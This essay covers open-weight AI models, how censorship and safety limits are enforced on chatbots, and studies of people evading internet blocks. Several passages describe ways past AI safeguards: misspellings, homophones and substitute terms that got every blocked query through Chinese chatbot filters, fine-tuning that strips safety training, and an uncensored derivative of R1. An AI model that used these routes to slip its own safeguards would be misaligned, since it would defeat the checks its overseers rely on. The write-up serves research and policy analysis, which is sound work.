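# Open-weight AI models, state censorship and the enforcement of limits on what models do

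## How rules are attached to a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to questions or instructions. The same model can reply differently depending on where it runs. In March 2025, for the paper *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked five Chinese chatbots "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" The question is about the Beijing protests that the army put down in June 1989, a subject China's censors suppress. Four of the chatbots (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao) blocked the Chinese version of the question on every attempt, before the underlying model wrote anything.

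DeepSeek also publishes its models as files, so anyone with the hardware can run one on a private computer without the company's blocking software. The answers then depend on how the developer trained the model. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek's R1 model, even outside the company's service, gave a stock apology when asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. Fortune (2025) used a MacBook Pro to run a much smaller model, one of several that DeepSeek had made by training other companies' models on R1's output. That model answered questions about the massacre. Moving a model off the company's servers therefore removes the blocking software but may leave trained refusals in place.

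An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. The weights and some standard software together form a working model. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the two terms because most developers who publish weights do not publish the training data or code.

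A hosted service is a model that runs on a provider's computers and is reached through a website, an app or a programming interface. The provider can see the questions and can change or withdraw the model at any time. Local use means running the model on hardware that the user controls, without a provider. Between these two cases, a third company can download the weights and offer its own hosted service, with its own filters or none.

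### Five places to enforce a rule

A company or government that wants to limit what a model says can act at five points.

| Point of enforcement | Who controls it | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer and, indirectly, whoever controls what the web contains | Still has its effect, and is hard to reverse |
| Refusal training | The developer | Travels with the weights, but further training can remove it |
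| Service-side filters | The company that runs the service | Absent |
| Decision to release the weights | The developer, and its government if it steps in | Used up: nobody can recall the copies |
| Law on hosts and possessors | Governments, with platforms as their main instrument | Still applies, to those whom the authorities can find |

A model learns from text that its developer collects, much of it from the web, and states can influence that text without dealing with the developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies which found that government control of the media already affects what models say, through their training data. State media's share of the data can be large where little other text exists. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduced a collection of 118 million state media articles,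 put that share at up to 17.8% of web data for Uyghur. A developer outside China that trains on the open web takes in this material too, whether or not it has agreed to a content rule.

Developers can also leave text out of the training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, counts filtering out hazardous material among the most durable defences available, because a later user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never acquired. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a document or through a search tool, and researchers do not yet know which texts give rise to which abilities. Filtering is even less practical for political content. Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to keep all objectionable material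 out of training data on this scale, and a model can also make up a forbidden statement.

In refusal training, which follows the main learning phase, the developer trains the model to decline or deflect certain requests. R1 sometimes declines with an apology, but Naseh and colleagues found that it far more often deflects by reciting an official position, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too.

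A user who downloads a model can also undo its safety training by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples is enough. An attacker can ask the model itself to write them. A published copy that has been altered to refuse less is called an uncensored derivative. The American company Perplexity made one from R1, named R1-1776, after identifying about 300 censored topics and assembling 40,000 prompts on them. This work takes skill and computing power, but once one team has published an altered copy, everyone else can download it.

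A service-side filter is separate software that blocks a question or an answer. To locate such filters, Ablove and colleagues asked each of the five chatbots 80 sensitive questions, in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese, and decrypted the traffic between the chatbots and their own browser. They found blocking when the question arrived, after the service had searched the web, and while the answer was on its way to the user. One exchange with Qwen shows that the filter is separate from the model. When the researchers asked who leads China, the model wrote that Xi Jinping does, and the text reached their computer, but the web page showed a content security warning instead.

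Companies add filters to models already trained to refuse because refusal training works only most of the time. The same question can draw different replies on different attempts, and users have found many phrasings that get past the training. China's rules for public chatbots hold the provider responsible for what its service generates, so a model that only tends to refuse does not satisfy them. Filters on incoming questions were very consistent, but filters on answers stopped the same query in all five runs in only 29 of 349 cases. The researchers got every blocked question through by using misspellings, words that sound alike and instructions to use substitute terms. Someone who runs the model locally does not need these tricks, because the filter stays on the company's servers. Local users can install their own filter, which helps against accidents, but they can also switch it off.

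Everything so far assumes that the developer has released the weights, but whether to release them is a separate decision with several options. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access: models that outsiders cannot use at all, models available through apps or programming interfaces, models that customers can fine-tune through an interface but never possess, and models that anyone can download in full. A developer can make a model more open at any time but cannot take back weights it has released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because a release in one country makes the model available in every country.

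Some developers now release open-weight models in stages. Z.AI did this voluntarily with its GLM-5.3 model. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for such releases.

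Governments can override a developer's decision about whether to publish weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing certainly has the means to stop Chinese companies from publishing them, and infers from the release of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* points out that having the weights lets government, financial and military users work offline on classified data, with no foreign provider able to cut them off. Open weights therefore appeal to state institutions because of the same independence that lets private users avoid filters.

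Once copies of a model are in circulation, rules can still be applied to people. Most downloads come from a few platforms, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, and a platform can take a model down. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but not to motivated ones, who can find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Tse and colleagues note that when someone alters a model and uploads the new version, the original restrictions on use do not reliably carry over. A law can go further and bind the companies that run a model for others, or anyone who keeps a copy. Such a law is hard to enforce against a private holder because local use leaves no record with a provider, so the authorities would have to learn of the copy some other way.

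### Fear, friction and flooding

A determined person can get around the limits, which is known as circumvention, at nearly every one of these points. Internet censorship has had the same weakness for decades, since a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer elsewhere, opens most blocked websites. In *Censored* (2018), a study of the Chinese internet, the political scientist Margaret E. Roberts asks why governments bother with censorship that people can evade. She argues that the gaps serve the censor, and that this kind of censorship works less like a ban than like a tax, because it adds to the time, money and trouble needed to get some information.

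Fear is the most familiar method of censorship. The state announces what it forbids and punishes people who disobey. But a threat has to be visible, and visible censorship can provoke opposition. *Censored* compares pairs of similar social media posts by similar users, where censors had deleted one post and left the other. Users whose posts were deleted were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship. In an experiment, people who ran into a simulated block page kept looking for the topic and afterwards expressed less support for internet regulation. China concentrates its intimidation on journalists, activists and others with a large audience.

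Friction is cost, delay or inconvenience that deters most people without making access impossible. It works because readers have far more material than they can use, and few will struggle to reach one item when others are easy to get. Roberts analysed a 2015 survey of city dwellers in China in which only 5% of respondents had ever got past the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Most of the others said that it was inconvenient, that they did not know how, or that they saw no reason to, rather than mentioning fear. In 2014, about 1.7% of internet users in Hong Kong, where Twitter was open, posted on it on a given day, against 0.2% in mainland China, where it was blocked. Some of that difference may reflect a preference for Sina Weibo, a close substitute on the mainland, but friction works partly because convenient substitutes exist.

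Flooding makes alternative information easier to find. Newspapers run coordinated stories and paid commenters fill discussions with praise or irrelevancies, so that the unwelcome subject gets less attention. Roberts told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding both reroute internet users without making the censorship obvious. Flooding now also reaches language models, because the articles a state places to crowd out others end up in the web text that developers use for training. Waight and colleagues traced this route.

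A partial barrier also has a political use. According to *Censored*, people who get past the firewall tend to be young, educated, politically aware and able to read English, and the firewall separates them from the wider public they would need to reach. A small group is also easier to watch. The barrier is weakest when demand suddenly rises. Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes a talk in which Roberts called this the "Achilles heel" of friction, because people will make the effort to get around the barrier in a crisis or after an abrupt and visible act of censorship.

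An open-weight model is another way around censorship, and using one takes hardware, time and know-how. On Roberts's account, the model's existence is little evidence of whether censorship has failed. Judging that requires knowing what share of the people able to use a circumvention tool do use it, and what they use it for.

### Content rules and safety restrictions

Roberts writes about rules that shape what a population reads. A content rule, in this sense, is a state requirement about what a model may generate or a publication may publish, such as China's ban on content that incites subversion. A safety restriction is meant to prevent serious harm, for example by having a model refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks. It targets a few dangerous users, or a model that might itself act dangerously, and most people will never notice it.

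Censorship and misuse prevention have different purposes, but the software often looks the same. Companies outside China also combine refusal training with filters on questions and answers, and they do it to prevent misuse. Naseh and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of refusal by comparing models. They call a refusal "global" if models from different companies share it, as with requests for hacking instructions, and "local" if it is specific to one model and reflects its owner's policies. They first tried to test for censorship with an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but a model from OpenAI also refused about 83% of them, because many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting.

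Agreement between companies is only a rough guide to a rule's purpose, since companies can share a political taboo and can disagree about a real danger. But the purpose determines what would count as failure. A content rule fails if what the public at large knows or discusses changes, while a safety restriction may fail if there is a single attack. Whether open-weight models defeat a given rule therefore depends on how many people use them to get around it and how many would have to do so to defeat its purpose.

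## Free uncensored internet for Beijing students

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months and recorded which foreign websites they visited. People who say in surveys that getting past the Great Firewall is inconvenient may be deterred by the inconvenience, or they may have no interest in the sites it blocks. The experiment separated these explanations by removing the inconvenience. It is relevant to open-weight models because publishing a model's weights also gives people access to information without giving them a reason to look for it.

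### The sample and the groups

According to the article's full draft, Chen and Yang (2018), 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities completed a first survey in November 2015. Of these, 1,490 attended an elite university reputed to be the most liberal in China. The other 317 attended a slightly lower-ranked university, where the researchers stopped recruiting early because of political pressure. The invitations described a study of students' attitudes in an age of globalisation and did not mention censorship.

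Of the students, 331 already used a circumvention tool. The researchers followed them for comparison and randomly divided the remaining 1,476 into four groups. The final survey, in April 2017, reached 1,372 students, including 242 of the existing users. Students dropped out at similar rates in every group. Some accounts give the sample as roughly 1,400, the number in the final survey, including the summary by Stanford University's SCCEI, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* Others give it as 1,800, the number at the start.

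| Group | Assigned | Completed the final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Neither access nor encouragement | 185 | 137 |
| Encouragement only | 328 | 259 |
| Access only | 313 | 244 |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | 490 |
| Existing users (not randomised) | 331 | 242 |

"Access" meant a free subscription to one of the best circumvention services on the Chinese market, which normally cost $25 a month. It took less than a minute to set up and then ran by default on computers and phones. If the tool had been slow or awkward, that might have explained low use. The researchers presented the subscription as a lottery prize and also gave 100 students a year's premium membership of Youku, a Chinese video site. Of the Youku winners, 86% activated their accounts within a week, so students were evidently reading the messages.

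The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that introduced blocked websites and pointed out that foreign outlets often reported sensitive events differently. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes, whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. One question asked what share of China's underground water was polluted. The encouragement-only group received the same material without the tool so that the researchers could check the effect of the messages alone, which changed students' survey answers very little.

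The service logged about 1.5 billion clicks, and students knew about the logging. The logs covered only visits to foreign websites by students who had activated the tool. They recorded how long a student spent on Google or YouTube but not what the student searched for or watched, because those sites encrypt their traffic. Surveys at the start, after six months and at the end tested students' knowledge and recorded their beliefs and plans.

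Students in China might hide their political opinions in a survey, so Chen and Yang tested for this too. They asked half the sample directly whether they completely trusted the central government. The other half said only how many statements in a list they agreed with, which concealed their answer to any single one. The share without complete trust was 68.9% by direct question and 69.7% by the list, which suggests that students were not hiding much.

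### What the students read

Of the students who received access alone, 55% activated the tool, and about 40% became active users, meaning they used it on more than 40 days after the encouragement period. They spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including 17.5 minutes on Google's services, nearly 23 minutes on entertainment sites and about 11 seconds on the *New York Times*. Fewer than 5% of active users visited foreign news sites more than twice a week, and active users did not read more news as the months passed.

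Among students who also received encouragement, 68% activated the tool. The newsletters had no visible effect on what the students read, so the problem was not simply that they had never heard of these outlets. Once the quizzes began, those who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times*, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. Across everyone offered the tool, including those who never installed it, encouragement added an average of 3.4 minutes a week for the rest of the experiment. That is a small amount, though the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 12.9 minutes a week on its website.

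Encouraged students also spent more time on Wikipedia, which nobody had paid them to visit, and they read more news in weeks when domestic media had left more out. The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) gives the example of the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution in May 2016, which Chinese media barely covered. Students with access and encouragement spent about nine minutes on the *New York Times* around the anniversary, compared with about two minutes for students with access alone.

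When the free subscriptions ran out, the researchers offered a renewal at $4.50 a month. About 23% of the students given both access and encouragement paid for it. The share rises to 52% if it includes those who said they would buy another tool, though a stated intention is weaker evidence than a payment. Fewer than 1% of the students without access bought the subscription. Nearly 21% of the students given access without encouragement also intended to keep it, although they had read almost no foreign news, so they seem to have found search, social media and entertainment worth paying for.

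### What they came to know and believe

In the final survey, students with access and encouragement answered on average 0.9 more questions correctly, out of seven about recent censored events, than students without access. They did no better on events that domestic media had covered. They were also 42.4% more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China over the previous decade, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Almost nobody in any group claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had invented to detect guessing.

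Their opinions changed more than their knowledge. Compared with students who had not read the foreign news, they rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and its economic performance 1.25 points lower. The researchers paid for accurate guesses about the economy, and these students expected China's to grow by 5.92% in 2017, 0.9 percentage points less than the other students expected. But reading uncensored news did not always make students more accurate. Their average forecast for the Shanghai stock index at the end of 2017 was 3,046, and it closed at 3,307.

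The changes in students' plans mostly concerned leaving China. The share planning to go to graduate school abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher among students with access and encouragement than among the other students, 21.1% of whom planned to do so. These students also discussed politics somewhat more often, but they were no more likely to report taking part in protests or to plan to vote in local elections. All of these results are self-reported, although the list test gives some reason to believe the students' answers.

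### Access and demand

Chen and Yang explain the results by distinguishing access to information from demand for it, meaning whether people think it is worth reaching. More than 99% of the students knew that China censors the internet, but many doubted that a foreign report would add much to a domestic one. Students who already used circumvention tools rated foreign outlets more highly from the start, and the encouraged students came to do so during the experiment. Fear of the authorities is a less likely explanation, since a few dollars would hardly persuade someone who was afraid.

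The draft models this as a "one-armed bandit" problem, a standard way to describe choosing between a known reward and an uncertain one. In each period a reader picks either a domestic outlet, which has a fixed value D, or a foreign outlet, whose value depends on how often it reports things the domestic one leaves out. Reaching the foreign outlet costs C. F is the best average return, after that cost, that the reader expects from trying the foreign outlet for a while, with the option of switching back. The reader tries it only if F is greater than D.

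A free tool cuts C to zero, which raises F, but F still stays below D if the reader's opinion of the foreign outlet is low enough. The reader then never tries the outlet, so they never see evidence against their low opinion and make the same choice in every later period. Paying them to look at a few issues provides that evidence, and if their opinion rises enough, they keep reading without payment.

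This explanation fits the data well, but so do others. Students may have formed a habit, or may have needed a push to get through a one-time effort. The researchers did not design the experiment to separate learning from habit. Whichever explanation is right, making a tool free did not by itself get students to read the news, and that matters more for judging circumvention tools.

### From a dormitory to a university

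Low demand would not protect a censor if a handful of readers told everyone else what they had learned. Chen and Yang could measure this because students at both universities lived four to a room, and chance determined which of them had a roommate with access and encouragement. They estimate that a student who knows about a sensitive event passes it on to a given roommate about 12% of the time. (The draft puts the figure at 12.7 percentage points in its introduction and 11.8% in its estimates.)

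The draft suggests several reasons for the low rate. Students who have not heard of an event do not know to ask about it, and those who have heard of it tend to assume everyone else has too. Raising a sensitive subject may feel risky, and domestic messaging services delete posts about it. But politics may not be the main obstacle. The draft cites a rate of 10.3% for politically neutral information among Harvard undergraduates, so students may not tell each other much in general.

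To find out what would happen if every student had access, Chen and Yang simulated a whole student body and asked how many would correctly answer a question about the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of records on offshore companies. The simulation works as follows:

1. Set the share of students who actively read foreign news.
2. For each student, work out how many of the three roommates are readers.
3. Use the experiment's results to predict whether the student, and each roommate, has learned of the event by reading.
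4. Apply the transmission rate to the roommates who know, to predict whether the student hears of it from them.
5. Count the students who know by either route.

A rough calculation shows why a few readers make so little difference. If 5% of students read foreign news and are housed at random, the average student has 0.15 roommates who read it. With a 12% transmission rate, this raises the student's chance of hearing about an event by less than two percentage points. The actual increase would be even smaller, because users of circumvention tools tend to live together. About 75% of existing users had at least one roommate who also used such a tool, compared with 27% of other students.

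In the simulation, giving every student free access raises the share who answer correctly by only 3 percentage points. Adding encouragement raises it by another 30 points, to 98%, which implies a starting point of about 65%. Roommates account for about half the increase, because even a low transmission rate adds up once most rooms have several readers. If students then had to pay for their own access, the share would stay above 90%.

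The result for access alone is more convincing. Of the 11 news items that Chen and Yang tested, students were most likely to learn about the Panama Papers by reading. If free access barely increases knowledge of that event, it should do even less for obscure ones. Choosing that event also inflates the 98% figure. The prediction for after the subsidy ends also assumes that 72% of newly exposed students would pay for access, far more than the 23% who bought the subscription.

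Any such simulation also assumes that the rest of society stays the same. If millions of people gained access at once, the government might crack down, or reading foreign news might become ordinary and stop being risky. The measured transmission rate covers only roommates, but students also talk to other people. Chen and Yang nevertheless doubt that programmes that only supply circumvention tools, such as one funded by the US State Department, will achieve what their supporters hope. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. They also don't think China could safely take the firewall down, because foreign outlets could then advertise to Chinese readers and create the demand that is missing now.

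### A crisis that raised demand

Demand can also rise without anyone paying for it. On 23 January 2020 the Chinese government locked down Wuhan, where COVID-19 had broken out, and restrictions soon spread across the country. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) used traces of online activity to see whether people then looked abroad for information. Margaret Roberts's account of friction predicts that they would, and she co-wrote the paper.

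People in mainland China had to get around the firewall to use Twitter or Chinese-language Wikipedia, which were both still blocked. The researchers found one VPN app still available in Apple's Chinese app store, and its download ranking rose around the time of the lockdown and stayed high. They also collected 1.4 million tweets that carried a location in mainland China. The number of people posting in Chinese rose by 40% immediately after the lockdown and was still about 10% above its earlier level in the longer term. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, Twitter activity doubled and was still at that level 30 days later. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia rose from about 12.8 million in December 2019 to 14.7 million a day between mid-February and the end of April, though some of those readers will have lived outside China.

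New users looked for more than news about the virus. The researchers sorted popular Twitter accounts by type and compared their new followers from the mainland with those from Hong Kong, where the firewall does not apply. International news agencies, citizen journalists and activists gained disproportionately many mainland followers. State media gained few, and entertainers lost some ground. Chang and colleagues estimate that by the end of the lockdown, citizen journalists and political bloggers had 3.6 times as many followers as otherwise expected, and activists about three times as many. About 88–90% of the new mainland followers of these sensitive accounts were still following them a year later.

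Wikipedia page views allow a comparison with countries where the site was open. The first column below gives the change in all page views from December 2019 to each country's lockdown, with 1.00 meaning no change. The other columns show how views of particular pages changed relative to the rest of Wikipedia.

| Wikipedia language | All pages | Current leaders | Past leaders | Pages the state had once blocked individually |
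|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.09 | 1.86 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Persian | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Russian | 1.23 | 1.73 | 0.90 | – |
| German | 1.16 | 2.36 | 1.21 | – |
| Italian | 1.47 | 3.29 | 1.17 | – |

Readers in most of these languages looked up their current leaders, as one would expect in an emergency. Interest in past leaders rose strongly and stayed high only on Chinese Wikipedia. The smaller German and Italian increases came from brief spikes that did not match the lockdowns. Chinese readers also turned to pages unrelated to the virus, such as those on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. People who had got past the firewall for one purpose found material that the government had kept from them for years. Iranians could already read the pages that their government had once blocked, and they showed no extra interest in them.

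Although the effect was large compared with previous use, it was small compared with the population. Chang and colleagues roughly estimate that Twitter gained 320,000 users in China, by applying the 10% increase to an earlier estimate of 3.2 million users. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of China's internet users, who numbered more than 721 million in 2016. The effect on public opinion is unknown. Support for the Communist Party rose in surveys over the same period, perhaps because people approved of its response to the pandemic or compared it favourably with what they read about the United States.

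Later crises have also led people to circumvent censorship. Freedom House reports that many people got around the firewall to share information on Twitter and Instagram during protests against the "zero-COVID" restrictions. A government can also unintentionally increase demand for circumvention by suddenly blocking a service that people already use.

### From blocked websites to downloaded models

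People who can download an open-weight model are in much the same position as the access-only students, except that running a model locally takes more effort than installing a VPN, which took under a minute. Although the VPN was free, 45% of those students never activated it, and most of the rest ignored the news. Without demand, a downloadable model is likely to change as little as the free VPN did.

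It is unclear how far the students' behaviour generalizes to other people. Students at an elite university are curious and good with technology, so they should be more likely than most people to use a new tool and explore with it. But they also have comfortable prospects under the present system and know more to begin with. In the experiment, uncensored news had larger effects on students from poorer families and on those whose parents were not Party members. The wider public might be less likely to adopt such a tool but more affected by it if they did.

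A chatbot also differs from a newspaper, whose front page shows readers events they had never heard of. A chatbot mostly answers what its user asks, and people cannot ask about an event they do not know took place. The same problem limited what roommates learned from one another. The encouraged students returned to the *New York Times* for fresh news, but a downloaded model without a search tool has no information about events after its training. Still, asking a chatbot a follow-up question takes almost no effort, and a model's answer to a harmless question about history may mention a censored event.

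The harder case is someone who downloads a model for programming or translation and so also has a source of political answers. Students given access without encouragement were in a similar position, since they used uncensored Google and could have searched for any forbidden subject. Yet they scored only 0.12 standard deviations higher on the study's overall index of knowledge than students given neither access nor encouragement, a difference that could easily be chance. Students given both scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than those given neither. This counts against the idea that people who adopt a tool for other reasons will gradually start using it to learn about politics.

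Evidence from the lockdown points the other way, but the people who got around the firewall in early 2020 were often already looking for information that official sources had been slow to release. A programmer with a local model is more like the students, at least in ordinary times. In a crisis, the programmer might have questions that a domestic service would refuse to answer, and would already have the model installed.

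## What people did when ChatGPT and popular apps were blocked

The Beijing students received a tool for reaching material that most of them had never looked for, but people may behave differently when they lose a service they already use. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, over privacy concerns. Access returned on 28 April. Because the ban was sudden and applied to a single country, researchers could compare Italians with people in nearby countries who still had the service.

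### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT using GitHub, a website that stores programmers' code and keeps a public record of most changes they make. An earlier version of the study, from April 2023, followed about 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. The revised version, which supersedes it, covers more than 36,000 users and finds no significant change in output overall.

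Both versions use a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is:

effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The second bracket removes changes that happened everywhere, such as people slowing down before Easter. The revision compares four working days before the ban with four after it, with Austria, France and Spain as the other countries. It also allows for each user's normal level of activity and for different trends in Italy and elsewhere. On an average day, about 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub, such as submitting code. The ban raised the Italian share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

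That average combines different effects on newer and older users. Italians who had opened their GitHub accounts in 2017 or later became about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Users with older accounts showed no clear change in output but closed slightly fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code whose errors they could not spot, or that it was a distraction. The increase in accepted changes remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, but the increase in output becomes borderline. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier or before Easter 2022.

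The revision does not explain why the headline result changed. Its larger sample is no longer limited to professionals, who may have relied on ChatGPT differently. The first version also measured hourly output, whereas the main results of the revision record only whether a user did anything on a given day, which would miss someone who kept working but did half as much. The change of measure cannot be the whole explanation, because the revision gives similar results when it counts actions instead. A 50% fall would also have been surprising because GitHub's own AI coding assistant, Copilot, kept working throughout the ban.

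The evidence on circumvention changed less between versions. Nobody publishes daily figures for VPN use, so Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at Google searches about VPNs and at the use of Tor, a free network that hides a user's location. They fitted a statistical model to data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Italy's index of VPN searches was 52 points above that estimate on the first working day after the ban, and averaged about 21 points above it over the week. The number of people connecting through Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, averaged about 9% above the estimate, while ordinary Tor connections barely rose.

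Italians started looking for ways around the ChatGPT ban almost immediately. It is unclear how many succeeded, because the search index only shows searches relative to Italy's total search traffic, and Tor is only one of several tools. Searches fell back within days, which could mean that people had installed a VPN or lost interest. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers.

### Scientists in countries barred from ChatGPT

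Italy's ban lasted four weeks. In China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, ChatGPT was officially unavailable from its launch in November 2022. OpenAI imposed the first barrier by requiring anyone opening an account to have an internet address and a phone number from a supported country. China added a state barrier and told its large technology companies not to offer ChatGPT. Someone who buys a ready-made account gets past OpenAI's phone number check, but still needs a VPN or a relay server to get past a national firewall.

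Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, estimated how much scientists in these countries used ChatGPT anyway. They examined about 340,000 preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before a journal has reviewed them. They looked for signs of ChatGPT in the word choice, because its early versions overused words such as "delve" and "intricate" and underused others. They had ChatGPT polish abstracts that scientists had posted before it existed, then trained four standard text classifiers to tell the originals from the polished versions. Each classifier estimates the probability that ChatGPT was used on an abstract, and the abstract counts as assisted if the average of the four estimates is above one half.

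The classifier flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, almost all of which must be false alarms. These were no more common overall in countries without access, which matters because commercial detectors have tended to mistake non-native English speakers' writing for machine-written text. Bao and colleagues also tested the classifier on 70 papers whose authors had declared their use of AI, and it did better than two widely used commercial detectors.

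By August 2023, about 22% of preprints from China showed signs of ChatGPT use, compared with 11% from countries with legal access. The table gives the estimated difference in use between countries without legal access and those with it, after adjusting for subject and month. A positive number means higher use where ChatGPT was barred.

| Preprints compared | First ten weeks | November 2022 to March 2024 |
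|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Computing, mathematics, physics and related fields | −2.1 points | +2.2 points |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 points | +2.2 points |

In the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public, none of the differences was statistically significant. The restrictions may have slowed some computer scientists and physicists a little at the start, but if so they soon caught up. The gap in favour of the barred countries opened before Baidu released its Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, so a legal Chinese alternative cannot explain it. More than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the finding is largely about Chinese scientists.

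Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective, but they show only that the restrictions failed to keep use low. Scientists who have to publish in a second language gain more from an AI editor, so use in China might have been higher without the barriers. The comparison within Asia was meant to account for this, but it works only if scientists in China and in, say, South Korea wanted the tool equally. The method also detects only one use of ChatGPT, polishing an abstract. If scientists with legal access used it more for programming or reading, the comparison would not capture that. The classifier was also not designed to tell ChatGPT apart from other models, including open-weight ones such as Meta's LLaMA, which some authors may have used in the later months.

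Still, the scientists had strong reasons to get around the block and needed little technical skill to do it. Sellers soon offered approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through relay servers.

### How many Russians use a VPN

Russia has blocked services that much of its population used every day. *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making* (Kolomychenko, 2026) reports that officials who began systematic online censorship in 2012 expected only a handful of people to evade it, and for some years they were right. That changed when the state began restricting Instagram, Facebook and YouTube after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It later restricted the messaging apps Telegram and WhatsApp too. OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, reports that Telegram's availability to users without a VPN fell to 5% in the first ten days of April 2026.

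Nobody knows exactly how many Russians use VPNs. The Moscow Times (2026) quotes Alexei Kozlyuk of the VPN Guild, an industry association, who points out that if the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, could track every VPN connection, it could also block them. The best evidence available is from surveys, and the strongest are by the independent Levada Center, which interviews a representative sample of about 1,600 adults in their homes. *The audience of Internet users, social networks, messengers and VPN services* (Levada Center, 2024) reports that about a quarter of Russians used a VPN at least occasionally, a share that had hardly changed in two years. By March 2025 it had risen to 36%, with 20% using one regularly (Levada Center, *Problems with access to Internet resources and using VPN*, 2025).

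Other pollsters found further growth in 2026. The research group ExtremeScan put VPN use at 27% of internet users in September 2025 and 36% in March 2026. Its September figure is lower than Levada's from six months earlier, so it is safer to compare each pollster's results over time than to compare different pollsters. In April, more than half of Russians aged 18 to 45 told the polling company Russian Field that they used a VPN, as Kolomychenko reports. In June, the market research company MAR Consult found that 52% of its respondents used one, about half of them regularly, according to CNews' *MAR Consult* (2026).

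Downloads rose much faster than any of these figures. Meduza (2026), citing the newspaper *Kommersant*, reports that Russians downloaded VPN apps from Google's store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier. But downloads can overstate the number of new users, because many people install several VPNs as backups and users have to download another each time Roskomnadzor blocks one. Antipov (2026), in *VPN как коммунальный платёж* ("VPN as a utility bill"), describes people keeping several services at once and sharing access keys with relatives. Because of this sharing, downloads can also understate the number of users, since one download or subscription can serve a whole family.

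Blocking almost certainly raised VPN use in Russia. We can't observe what would have happened without the blocks, but in Levada's surveys VPN use stayed flat while restrictions changed little and rose when the state restricted more of what people used. In MAR Consult's survey, 61% of VPN users said they wanted to reach blocked sites and services, far more than gave any other reason. VPN users are not mainly dissidents. Levada found in 2025 that 46% of those who disapproved of Vladimir Putin's work as president used a VPN, as did about a third of those who approved. Age made a larger difference, with 62% of people under 24 using one, while 84% of older respondents did not.

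### What the Russian blocks still achieved

Levada Center's *Use of the Internet, social networks, messengers, artificial intelligence* (2025) found that by March 2025 YouTube's Russian audience had almost halved after the authorities slowed the site down, while the domestic video site Rutube had gained viewers. Levada also found that VPN use was up by 13 percentage points that month. Many viewers evidently got a VPN, and many others found something else to watch.

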